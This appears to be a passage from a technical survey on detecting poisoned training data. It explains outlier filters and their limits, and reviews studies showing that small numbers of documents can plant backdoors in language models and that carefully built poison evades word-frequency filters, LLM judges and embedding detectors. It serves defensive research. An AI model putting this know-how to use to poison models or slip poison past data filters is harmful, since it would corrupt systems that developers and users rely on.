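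Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, deal with this by whitening the data, which means rescaling them so that clean examples would have a variance of 1 in every direction. The wide direction then has variance 1 and the narrow one 2.7, so the poison becomes visible. The scale has to come from the clean examples, because dividing by the spread of the mixed data would bring the narrow direction down to 1 as well and erase the signal. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimate $\hat\mu$ of the clean mean and $\hat\Sigma$ of the clean covariance (the table of variances and correlations), and compute $\tilde h_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i - \hat\mu)$. Their score is

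$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\, \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\| - 1}\right)$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened data. Setting $\alpha = 0$ weights all directions equally, so the score is just the squared length of $\tilde h_i$ divided by the number of dimensions. A very large $\alpha$ counts only the direction of greatest spread. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, a compromise for poison that spreads over several directions.

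Liu, Ting and Zhou describe the isolation forest in *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*. The program picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value of it, and repeats this on the pieces until each example is alone or the process reaches a limit. These cuts form a tree. An example isolated after only a few cuts is probably unusual, so the score depends on the average number of cuts over many trees. With the ten sensor readings, a random first cut between 7 and 30 has a 74% chance of falling in the gap between 13 and 30. Each tree uses only a small random sample of the data, which reduces masking because the sample will contain few members of a planted group. According to Liu and colleagues, it also reduces swamping, in which anomalies make normal examples look strange.

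### Scores for text

All four detectors can work on text once a model has turned each passage into a list of numbers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) applied them to sentence embeddings, which place passages of similar meaning near one another. A filter can also score the words directly.

Perplexity measures how surprising a passage is to a language model. For a passage of $n$ tokens it is

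$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. This is the exponential of the average loss, so a loss of 0.98 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7. The reference set is whatever text the scoring model learned from. A meaningless string used as a trigger scores high, but so may valid text in a dialect or a language that the model has seldom seen. Averaging also hides short triggers in long documents. If five tokens in a document of 1,000 each have a loss 10 higher than usual, the average loss rises by 0.05 and the perplexity by only about 5%. An attacker who uses a fluent sentence as the trigger may not raise it at all.

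A word-frequency filter looks for words that are much more common in the suspect dataset than in a reference dataset. Draganov and colleagues compute

$$\text{ratio}(w) = \frac{f(w, D_{\text{suspect}})}{f(w, D_{\text{reference}}) + \lambda/|D_{\text{reference}}|}$$

where $f$ is the word's share of all words and $\lambda = 1$ prevents division by zero. Suppose that each dataset has a million words and that size means the number of words. A made-up trigger that appears 50 times in the suspect data and never in the reference has a ratio of 50, while "the" has a ratio near 1. The filter removes every example that contains even one word above the threshold. Longer examples have more chances to contain such a word, so the rule is harder on them. It also depends on the reference set covering the same subjects, since a medical dataset compared with general text would be full of apparent triggers.

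The most flexible method is to have a language model judge each example. In the version that Draganov and colleagues tested for a defender who does not know the attack, a judge model reads up to 1,000 random examples and describes any suspicious themes. It then marks every example in the dataset that fits those themes. The score is 0 or 1, the wording of the instructions sets the threshold, and the judge's general knowledge of what such data should look like serves as the reference set. A judge can detect meaning that word counts would miss, but this version works only if the first stage names the right theme. The judge did not stop the attack that Draganov and colleagues had designed, and neither did their word-frequency filter or the four detectors they ran on embeddings.

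### Where to set the threshold

The scores only rank examples, and a threshold determines which ones the filter removes. The usual ways of choosing that threshold all require knowledge the defender may lack.

One way to set the threshold is to discard a fixed share of each class, such as the most unusual 5%. If the data are clean, the false positive rate is then 5%. If an attacker's examples score lower than the most unusual clean ones, the filter removes those clean examples instead.

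Tran and colleagues tie the quota to the size of the attack, removing 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects. They use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes of 5,000. Suppose the defender expects at most 500 poisoned images, and an attacker has added exactly 500 to one class. The filter removes 750 images from that class, so even with a perfect ranking it discards 250 clean ones. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) finds the same minimum loss, half the assumed poisoned share, for the SPECTRE method. Tran and colleagues' algorithm also applies the same quota to every class, so the nine clean classes lose 750 images each. In total it discards at least 7,000 clean images, or 14%. Hayase and colleagues first try to identify the targeted class and filter only that one, which avoids most of this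 loss if they identify it correctly.

A wrong guess about the size of the attack does harm whether it is too low or too high. If the attacker had planted 1,000 images in the class, at least 250 would remain after filtering. If the attacker had planted none, all the removed images would be clean. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) criticise an earlier defence for needing the poisoned share as an input. They argue that nobody knows that share in practice, and that a wrong value does particular damage when there is no attack.

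A defender who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned can calibrate the threshold by running the filter on data believed to be clean and choosing a value that gives an acceptable false positive rate. For their word-frequency filter, Draganov and colleagues tried thresholds of 1, 1.1, 1.1² and so on, and took the lowest that flagged no more than 5% of the examples in Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers. This rate holds only for data like the calibration data. On a different clean dataset, the filter removed 3.6% of the examples, and the language-model judge, which had no comparable calibration, removed 7.8%. Calibration also does not measure the detection rate, which depends on what the attacker does.

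### What robust statistics can guarantee

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are arbitrarily wrong. Its guarantees are stronger than a record of success against known attacks, because they cover every attack within stated limits. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA*, use a demanding version of those limits. An adversary inspects all $n$ examples, removes up to $\varepsilon n$ of them and puts anything at all in their place. The share $\varepsilon$ must be small, the sample must be large enough for the number of dimensions, and the clean data must have thin tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare in every direction. (A somewhat broader condition, called stability, will also do.)

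When the data has many dimensions, a filter that checks examples one at a time can miss poisoned ones. Suppose the representation has 4,096 features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean example then lies about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ from the centroid. An attacker can put every poisoned example at that same distance but in a single direction, so that each one's distance looks normal. If these examples make up 5% of the data, they move the mean by $0.05 \times 64 = 3.2$. They also raise the variance in that direction from 1 to nearly 200, which a filter can detect.

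Iterative filtering makes use of this. In the simple version that Diakonikolas and colleagues describe before speeding it up, the program repeats four steps:

1. Find the direction in which the data spread out most.
2. Estimate robustly how much the clean data should spread in that direction.
3. If the observed spread is close to the estimate, stop.
4. Otherwise a small number of extreme examples must account for the excess, so remove some of them and start again.

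The ten sensor readings show the principle in one dimension. Their variance is 66.8, but the robust spread of 2.97 implies a variance of 8.8. Removing the two most extreme values, both 30, leaves a variance of 3.5. This is below the robust estimate of 4.9 for the remaining eight readings, so the filter stops.

Some poison may remain when filtering stops, but it is guaranteed not to distort the estimate much, because poison that did so would still be causing excess variance. *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025) uses the same logic. Its algorithm removes examples until the bad ones contribute little to the covariance, and the result is accurate if it hasn't removed too many good ones. For the direction of greatest spread, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the error grows roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$ and does not grow with the number of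 dimensions.

Real data often do not meet the conditions these filters assume. The robust covariance estimate in SPECTRE needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of poisoned samples. With 4,096 dimensions and 5% poison, that is several billion samples before constant factors, while each class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images. Hayase and colleagues therefore first compress the representation to far fewer dimensions, which may discard the direction that would have exposed the poison. Their guarantee also assumes that the clean data follow a bell curve in every direction, and representations inside a network may not.

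### Certified defences and web text

An accurate mean or covariance is only a means to an end, since the developer cares about the trained model. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, bound the damage to the model itself. An attacker who knows the clean data and the defence adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned examples to $n$ clean ones. The defender discards everything outside an accepted region $F$ and trains on the rest. The worst average loss that any such attacker can cause is then approximately at most

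$$\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

where the sum covers the clean examples. The first term is the model's average loss on clean data. The second is the loss on the single most harmful example that could get past the filter, multiplied by the number of times the attacker can afford to add it. If some model $\theta$ keeps both terms low, no attack within the budget can do much harm. The algorithm finds the bound by alternating between the worst accepted example and a small adjustment of the model in response. The examples it collects on the way form an actual attack, which shows how close the bound is to the truth.

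Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that combines centroid distance with the slab score. They first gave it the true centroids, which no real defender would know. With 30% poison added, the certificate limited the error to 7% on telling handwritten 1s from 7s and to 10% on telling photographs of dogs from fish. No attack they tried raised either error above 4%. When the filter had to compute its centroids from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%. The planted examples shifted a centroid, which rotated the slab so that it accepted examples it would otherwise have rejected. At 5% poison or less, the certificate still showed both image tasks to be safe.

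Text was more vulnerable even with the true centroids. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Each review was a list of counts for 89,527 words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. An attacker could use these words to build harmful examples that stayed within the accepted distances.

Training a language model on web text violates several of the assumptions behind the certificate. The bound requires a convex loss, roughly one with a single valley, so that training cannot get stuck in a bad place. Neural networks do not have a convex loss, and Steinhardt and colleagues state that their bounds are not valid without one. Computing the bound also requires the clean data, and nobody has a clean copy of the web. Because of this requirement, Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the bound for comparing defences at the design stage and not as a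 guarantee for a deployed system.

They also assume that the clean examples the filter removes have little effect on the model. Feldman's argument about rare subpopulations gives a reason to doubt this for web text, where a rare subject may appear in only a few unusual documents. Finally, they assume that loss on the training data is close to loss on new data, which is easier to satisfy with a very large dataset.

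The poisoned share may well be small too, but the certificate limits only average loss, so it covers indiscriminate poisoning, not backdoors. As with loss monitoring, a few hundred poisoned documents among millions hardly change the average, so a backdoor could work every time while average loss stays within the certified limit.

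## Whether poisoned examples are outliers: tests on classifiers

Filtering can work only if poisoned examples differ from ordinary data and a detector can pick up the difference. The classic tests of these two premises date from 2018 to 2022 and used image and text classifiers that are small by today's standards. More recent work, such as that of Draganov and colleagues, tests language models instead. The classifier results depended heavily on whether the attacker had planned for a filter.

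### Attacks that ignore the filter

Paudice and colleagues tested filters against attacks that earlier researchers had called optimal because they choose the poisoned examples that damage the model most. These attacks are not designed to avoid detection. An example far from the rest can have a very large loss under a linear classifier, so maximising damage alone pushes the poisoned examples to extreme positions. In an illustration with two features, a single poisoned point ended up at the edge of the permitted range, far from the clean examples of its class.

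Their simplest filter compared each new example with a set of trusted examples. It measured the distance to the fifth-nearest trusted example of the same class, and removed the new example if that distance was greater than 99% of the same distances measured among the trusted examples. In spam detection, adding poison equal to 20% of the training set raised the classifier's error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and filtering reduced it to 11.4%. In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the same share of poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and filtering reduced it to 7.0%.

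A cruder attack, which takes real emails and flips their labels at random, was harder to catch. The emails themselves are ordinary, and only the labels are wrong. With 20% poison of this kind, the error on spam was 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with one. Filtering undid less than half of this damage, compared with nearly all the damage from the "optimal" attack. Paudice and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off between doing damage and avoiding detection.

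The set-up favoured the defender, because the trusted set was as large as the training set (each had 200 emails for the spam task and 800 images for the digit task). Koh and colleagues point out that a defender who can collect a lot of trusted data could train on that data alone.

### Attacks that plan for the filter

Koh and colleagues gave the defender no trusted data, yet none of the existing attacks they tried could evade the five filters from the previous section (centroid, slab, loss, subspace and nearest neighbours). They also adapted a popular earlier attack so that its examples stayed within some of the filters' limits, but it never raised the error on the Enron spam dataset above 10%, from a base of 3%.

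Koh and colleagues then designed three attacks to evade the filters. The attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender applied one filter at a time, removed the highest-scoring 5% of each class, and trained a linear classifier on the rest. They judged each attack by its result against the filter that limited it most, since a real attacker might not know which filter to expect.

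The strongest attack raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. On Enron, each filter removed about 213 examples, more than the roughly 124 the attacker had added, but enough poisoned examples remained to cause this increase.

The attacks harmed image classifiers less than text classifiers. Error rose from 1% to 8% when telling dogs from fish, and hardly changed when telling 1s from 7s. This agrees with the certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues, which had shown that both tasks were safe at low levels of poison. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text tasks are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are less clearly separated, but they leave the question open.

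The attacks worked because an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples so that each looks normal. Placing them close together defeats the neighbour filter by masking, and it also weakens the subspace and training-loss filters. The group can create one of the main directions of variation in the data, which the subspace filter treats as normal. A model is also more likely to fit a group of similar examples than a lone one, because fitting one fits the rest, so their training loss is low.

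The centroid and slab filters are harder to manipulate, because 3% of the data cannot move a centroid far. But they accept everything within a certain region, so an attacker can shift the classifier with many examples that stay inside that region and are all displaced in the same harmful direction. These two filters were still the most useful. Without the centroid filter, an attacker could have changed the model arbitrarily. The slab filter reduced the damage by a few percentage points, as did the loss filter on Enron. The neighbour and subspace filters made almost no difference to the attacks.

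Adding 3% poison can raise error by 21 points because practical training minimises a loss that keeps growing as an answer gets further from the recorded one. A few badly fitted examples can then outweigh many well-fitted ones. If training simply chose the classifier with the fewest mistakes, this much poison could add only about 3 points of error on the training data, because the planted examples would make up only about 3% of the count, but finding that classifier is computationally hard.

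When Koh and colleagues tested attacks against the centroid filter, stronger regularisation generally increased the error. Regularisation penalises large weights, which reduces the influence of any single example. But the more constrained model could not fit both the poison and the clean data well, so it made more mistakes on clean data. A stronger penalty did sometimes help the loss filter catch more poison.

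All these experiments concern indiscriminate poisoning of linear classifiers. Koh and colleagues do not know whether their attacks would carry over to neural networks, where the outcome of training depends partly on chance. They also assume that nobody reads the data, though a person could have noticed that some of the poisoned emails were word counts that might not match any grammatical sentence.

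### Poison aimed at a single image

Targeted poisoning needs to change only a few of a model's answers, so it can disturb the data less. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tried to make neural networks misclassify one chosen image. They slightly altered a small share of the training images and kept the correct labels. The alterations align these images' combined gradient roughly with the gradient that would teach the network the wrong answer, so ordinary training on them moves the network towards that answer.

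On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, altering 0.05% of the images was enough for the attack to succeed 80% of the time against one common type of network. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, accuracy on all other images changed by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Geiping and colleagues also tested an outlier filter on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 2,000 images, or 4% of the dataset, all from one class of 5,000. When the filter removed 10% of the class, it caught 248 of the poisoned images on average (12.4%), compared with the 200 expected from random removal. When it removed 20%, it caught 467 (23.4%), compared with 400 at random. Both results are barely better than chance. In the network's internal representation, the poisoned images lay at much the same distances from their class centroid as the clean ones.

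The test was hard for the filter because poisoned examples made up 40% of the class and so strongly influenced what counted as normal. Most of the other CIFAR-10 experiments in *Witches' Brew* altered only 1% of the dataset.

A filter by Peri and colleagues removes an example if its label differs from those of its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. This should work well against the clean-label attack on the stop sign, because the altered speed-limit sign lies among stop signs and has a different label from them. The attack in *Witches' Brew* does not move the altered images next to the target, so their neighbours may well have the same label as they do.

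*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) tested this filter on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 from *Witches' Brew*, each with 500 altered images. The filter reduced the attack success rate only from 25% to 21%, and training took more than two hours instead of 15 minutes.

### The few examples that matter

Yang and colleagues found that most of the poisoned images in such an attack do nothing when the victim trains a network from scratch. They tried different subsets of 500 poisoned images to find the smallest that could produce the attack by itself. It contained about 8% of the images, or some 40, and the attack failed without them. When the victim retrained only the last layer of a ready-made network, the share was around 90%, because the attacker then has far fewer gradient values to match.

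A filter should therefore be judged by how many of the effective examples it catches, rather than by its overall detection rate. The effective images were neither those with the highest loss nor those the network was least confident about. Discarding images on either basis removed many clean ones and left much of the effective poison in place.

The effective images did have distinctive gradients. During training, each image's gradient moves away from those of its own class and towards the one that serves the attack. Because each image starts as a different photograph, the gradients take different paths. After a few passes through the data, each effective image therefore has a gradient unlike those of its class or of the other effective images.

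Yang and colleagues' filter, EPIC, looks for this isolation while training is under way:

1. Train normally for a while, so that the effective images have time to drift away.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative examples such that every example has a gradient close to that of some representative.
3. Assign each example to its closest representative.
4. Drop every representative that has no example but itself, and continue training.
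5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 every few passes.

To save time, the program compares only the gradients at the input to the network's last layer. The table shows results against the attack from *Witches' Brew* for a short training run of 40 passes and a standard one of 200. The EPIC results are for its lightest setting, which chooses a tenth of the data as representatives.

| Filter | Attack success, 40 passes | Accuracy, 40 passes | Attack success, 200 passes | Accuracy, 200 passes |
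|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 45% | 95.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 21% | 91.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 10% | 93.0% |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 11% | 90.9% |
| EPIC | 2.7% | 90.9% | 2.3% | 92.5% |

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, both designed for backdoors, prevented about three-quarters of the successful attacks in the long run, much better than the near-random filtering in *Witches' Brew* would suggest. However, the attacks in Yang and colleagues' datasets used a quarter as many poisoned images, with pixel changes half as large. If only a few dozen images matter, a filter may also stop the attack by removing a modest number of them.

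EPIC also did well against other attacks. It reduced the success rate of a hidden-trigger backdoor from 79% to 12%. For an attack on networks in which the victim retrained only the last layer, it reduced the rate from 86% to 1% without lowering accuracy. When Yang and colleagues doubled the permitted pixel changes in the *Witches' Brew* attack, it succeeded on 90% of undefended networks, 10% of those using EPIC's lightest setting, and none using the next setting up. Stronger settings reduced accuracy more. In the long training run, choosing 30% of the data as representatives lowered it to 87%.

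Yang and colleagues assume in principle that the attacker knows the defence, but they tested EPIC only against existing attacks, which were not designed to get past it. Their results therefore resemble those of Paudice and colleagues more than those of Koh and colleagues. They expect that attackers would find it difficult to adapt, because the effective examples' gradients would have to stay similar to one another throughout training. They do not test this, and they acknowledge that using different starting images deserves further study.

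### Can a filter tell a trigger from a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues object that no filter can detect backdoors without some assumption about the data or the attack. Suppose, for example, that a dataset contains fifty photographs of dogs with tennis balls, and a network trained on it learns to label any image containing a tennis ball as "dog". Dog owners may have uploaded the photographs innocently, or an attacker may have planted them to make the ball a trigger. The files could be identical in both cases, so a filter that examines only the data must produce the same result for both. It therefore either misses the attack or discards fifty valid photographs.

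To separate the two cases, Khaddaj and colleagues build a detector on the assumption that a backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. The assumption is plausible for a trigger that must work nearly every time, but an attacker who accepts a weaker effect could violate it.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, start from a different assumption. Their defender knows a set $P$ of all the changes that might serve as triggers, and knows that none of them alters the correct answer. (Making no change at all also belongs to $P$.) The defender can then measure a classifier $h$ by its robust loss, the share of examples that at least one of these changes makes it get wrong:

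$$L_P(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{p \in P}\;\mathbf{1}\left[h(p(x_i)) \neq y_i\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose $P$ includes adding a small yellow sticker. A clean stop sign adds nothing to the robust loss only if the classifier still answers "stop" when the sign has a sticker on it. But a planted stop sign with a sticker is labelled "speed limit", so the classifier must answer "speed limit" to fit it. With enough data, a classifier of limited flexibility cannot fit both kinds of example, so the lowest robust loss that training can reach stays high.

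The defender can therefore check the robust loss on the training set. A high loss is a sign of poison, while a low loss means that the classifier will resist every change in $P$. In a trial on handwritten digits, the robust loss after training rose with the share of poisoned examples.

Manoj and Blum also prove that filtering and robust learning are nearly the same problem. If a filter keeps almost all the clean examples and removes enough poison for the robust loss on the rest to be low, then minimising that loss produces a classifier that resists the triggers on new data. This holds when up to a third of the data is poisoned. Conversely, a defender can turn any learning algorithm that reliably produces such a classifier from poisoned data into a successful filter, provided that the poisoned share is at most a sixth and the algorithm tolerates twice that share. A defender in this setting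 therefore cannot avoid the difficulty of filtering by switching to another form of robust training. The filter can succeed without removing every poisoned example, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that most of them may be harmless.

The two theoretical papers are compatible. By putting tennis balls in $P$, the defender decides in advance that a ball should never count as evidence of a dog, so it no longer matters who put the balls in the training data. However, $P$ can be hard to write down. Listing small stickers is feasible, but a trigger in text can be a writing style, which may carry information that the model needs. Even with a complete list, finding the classifier with the lowest robust loss can take an impractical amount of computation.

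Manoj and Blum also work out when a backdoor is possible. The model must have enough spare capacity to give the attacker's answers on inputs with the trigger and still be right on all ordinary data. The weight $v$ in the toy model $wx + vt$ provides such capacity, since no ordinary example affects it. More generally, if clean data vary in only $s$ of a linear classifier's $d$ dimensions, the classifier has at least $d - s$ independent opportunities for a backdoor. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues later observed the same pattern in language models, although the theorem covers only classifiers with two classes.

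### How much the attacker has to know

In Koh and colleagues' main tests, the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, an advantage few outsiders would have. When the defender used an optimisation method or loss function the attacker did not expect, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage.

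Koh and colleagues defend the generous assumptions by arguing that a secure system should withstand a well-informed attacker. The assumptions are also less generous for targeted attacks, because an attacker who wants a particular input misclassified already knows that input. Koh and colleagues note that some earlier backdoor attacks needed no knowledge of the model, and one of them needed none of the training data either.

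An attacker who doesn't know the model is less likely to succeed, but may need only one success. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues prepared an attack on one type of network and tested it on that type and others. With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered and the smaller pixel changes, the attack succeeded in 45% of trials against the same type, 36% against a similar type and 8% against a more different one. They also uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet to Google's automated training service, whose models they could not inspect. The resulting model gave the attacker's label as its first answer in one run out of five, and included it among its top five answers in all five runs.

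Filters are still useful against people who reuse a published attack without checking it against any defence, and those people may well outnumber sophisticated attackers. To find out whether a filter also stops sophisticated attackers, a defender has to test it against attacks designed to evade it. Koh and colleagues warn that testing only against basic attacks can give a false sense of security.

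## Whether poisoned examples are outliers: tests on language and multimodal models

Most of the classifier attacks poisoned 1% or more of the training data. An outsider could hardly supply even 1% of a large language model's training text, and doing so would get harder as training sets grew. Souly and colleagues tested this reasoning by planting a fixed number of poisoned documents in training sets of very different sizes, and found that the number of documents mattered far more than their share of the data.

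### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main runs they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model output gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

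The researchers had the trained models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in fully trained models of all four sizes, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

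The same pattern held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. Success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even as they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

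If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents to succeed, the detection rate required to stop it rises with the number the attacker submits. Suppose that 100 poisoned documents are too few for the attack to work, as in the gibberish experiment. A filter must then catch 60% of the poisoned documents if the attacker submits 250, 90% if the attacker submits 1,000 and 99% if the attacker submits 10,000. Filters also remove clean text by mistake. Even if a filter caught all 420,000 poisoned tokens in the largest training set, wrongly removing 1% of the clean text would discard 2.6 billion tokens, or about 6,200 for each poisoned one.

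Souly and colleagues did not measure whether their backdoors survive the safety training that developers apply after pre-training. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also left filtering to future work. A perplexity filter should easily find documents full of random tokens.

### Poison that contains odd text

Filters work on conspicuous poison. Before testing their own attack, Draganov and colleagues ran their word-frequency filter and their language-model judge on a published dataset in which the poisoned examples contain the made-up trigger word "BadMagick". Without any information about the attack, both filters removed all the poisoned examples. The word-frequency filter removed no clean examples, and the judge removed 6% of them, which lacked the trigger but showed other kinds of bad behaviour.

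A dataset can also have an unusual theme without any unusual words. Draganov and colleagues tested defences on a set of examples about Israeli dishes, which other researchers had built to study how narrow training data change a model's general behaviour. The word-frequency filter removed none of these examples, even with a reference set suited to the attack. A judge given a full description of the attack removed all of them and no clean examples.

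### Poison that reads as ordinary text

Draganov and colleagues' own poison consists of short, ordinary answers to everyday instructions. These answers bias a model in favour of a chosen subject without openly mentioning that subject. The four subjects were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom.

The word-frequency filter removed between 4.1% and 5.1% of this poison, close to its false positive rate of 3.6%. The judge removed between 0.1% and 1.2%, below its false positive rate of 7.8%, so it removed poison less often than clean text. Even knowing the attack helped little. A word-frequency filter that used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference removed at most 5.4% of the poison, and a judge given a full description of the attack removed at most 5.8%.

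The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 Mini trained on the data left after filtering. Each figure is the share of 50 variants of the question "name your favourite" that the model answered with the attacker's subject. Models trained on clean data scored close to zero.

| Treatment of the data | Reagan | Catholicism | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 78% | 66% | 59% | 36% |
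| Word-frequency filter | 84% | 72% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge | 62% | 74% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge with a description of the attack | 68% | 46% | 55% | 32% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest | 68% | 50% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 34% | 0% | 36% |
| Rewriting every answer with another model | 24% | 32% | 22% | 52% |

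With only 50 questions, a difference of 10 or 15 points between two rows can be chance. The four detectors that work on embeddings did about as well as removing examples at random. The classifier was trained on labelled poison for the same four subjects, which no real defender would have, yet it stopped the attack for only one of them. Rewriting the answers reduced the effect for three subjects but did not remove it.

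The datasets behind these figures consisted entirely of poison, so the embedding detectors, which look for a minority that differs from the rest, had no clean majority to compare with. This doesn't explain the poor results of the word-frequency filter and the judge, because their standard for normal text comes from outside the dataset. Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoor version with 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, in which a reference to Reagan triggers a liking for Catholicism. The backdoor still worked after filtering by the judge with a description of the attack, and after rewriting.

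### Count or share

Unlike the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, this attack depended on the poisoned share. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow domain can make a model misbehave generally, and that this effect also depends on the share. In datasets of 6,000 examples, it appeared when between 25% and 75% of the data was bad. A feature inside the model became active at 5%, when tests of the model's answers still showed no misbehaviour.

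When an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the dataset, the attacker has to control much more of the data, which may be realistic for a small fine-tuning set but not for a web crawl. This dependence also explains why weak filtering achieves so little. If a dataset is 40% poison and a filter removes 6% of the poison and nothing else, the poisoned share only falls to 38.5%. If every example is poisoned, the share stays at 100% unless the filter removes them all.

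The difference probably depends on whether clean examples counteract the poisoned behaviour. Clean text without the trigger doesn't train the model's response to it, so adding more of that text doesn't remove the backdoor, just as it doesn't change the weight $v$ in the toy model $wx + vt$. A general preference for a subject has no trigger to separate it from normal behaviour, so clean answers to similar questions counteract it.

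### A few bad contributors among many

Tests of embedding detectors are fairer when poisoned examples are a small minority of the data. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a collection of mathematics problems. The poisoned examples read like normal material for a maths tutor, but they make the trained model more likely to reveal questions that other people contributed.

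They tried three anomaly detectors for text, each on the questions alone, the answers alone and the two together, and added a language-model judge, which makes ten configurations. They set the three detectors to flag 2% of the examples. Furukawa and Oprea scored the results by F1, which combines the detection rate (recall) with precision, the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

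Flagging 2% of examples at random would give an F1 of about 0.02. Five of the ten configurations found no poison, and the judge had an F1 of 0.024. The detector CVDD, applied to the answers, had the best F1 at 0.378, with a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388. The detector DATE, applied to the questions, had a slightly higher recall of 0.400, but only 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

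CVDD did far better than chance, so the poisoned answers stood out to some extent. Filtering with it would still leave about 60 of the 100 poisoned examples in the data, and 50 were enough for the attack. With 50, the share of other people's questions that an attacker could extract almost word for word from a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. Furukawa and Oprea tested the filters only for detection, so they did not measure how much filtering with CVDD would reduce the leak.

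### Filters that developers use on web data

The filters that developers routinely apply to web data are designed to remove low-quality data, not poison. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, rebuilt four public pipelines of these filters and ran real poison through them. Some of it was indiscriminate poison from Poison Fountain, a web service whose operator wants to spoil AI training data. The service sends newly generated text and code to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Three people checked a sample by hand and found false facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 68% of the documents.

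The StarCoder2 pipeline, which prepares program code, kept 93.6% of the service's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Filtering also hardly changed the proportion of defective code. Of the code documents that people had checked, 66.5% were defective before filtering, compared with 65.2% of those that passed. The pipeline checks a program's form, so it can miss well-formed code that does the wrong thing.

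The pipeline for the C4 dataset kept 50.8% of the service's text, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM's kept 0.1%. The low figures don't show that a pipeline recognised the poison, because most of the removals came from a single rule that rejects documents in which too few words contain a letter. The service's text imitates technical documentation, which is full of symbols, and the rule removed genuine documentation even more often.

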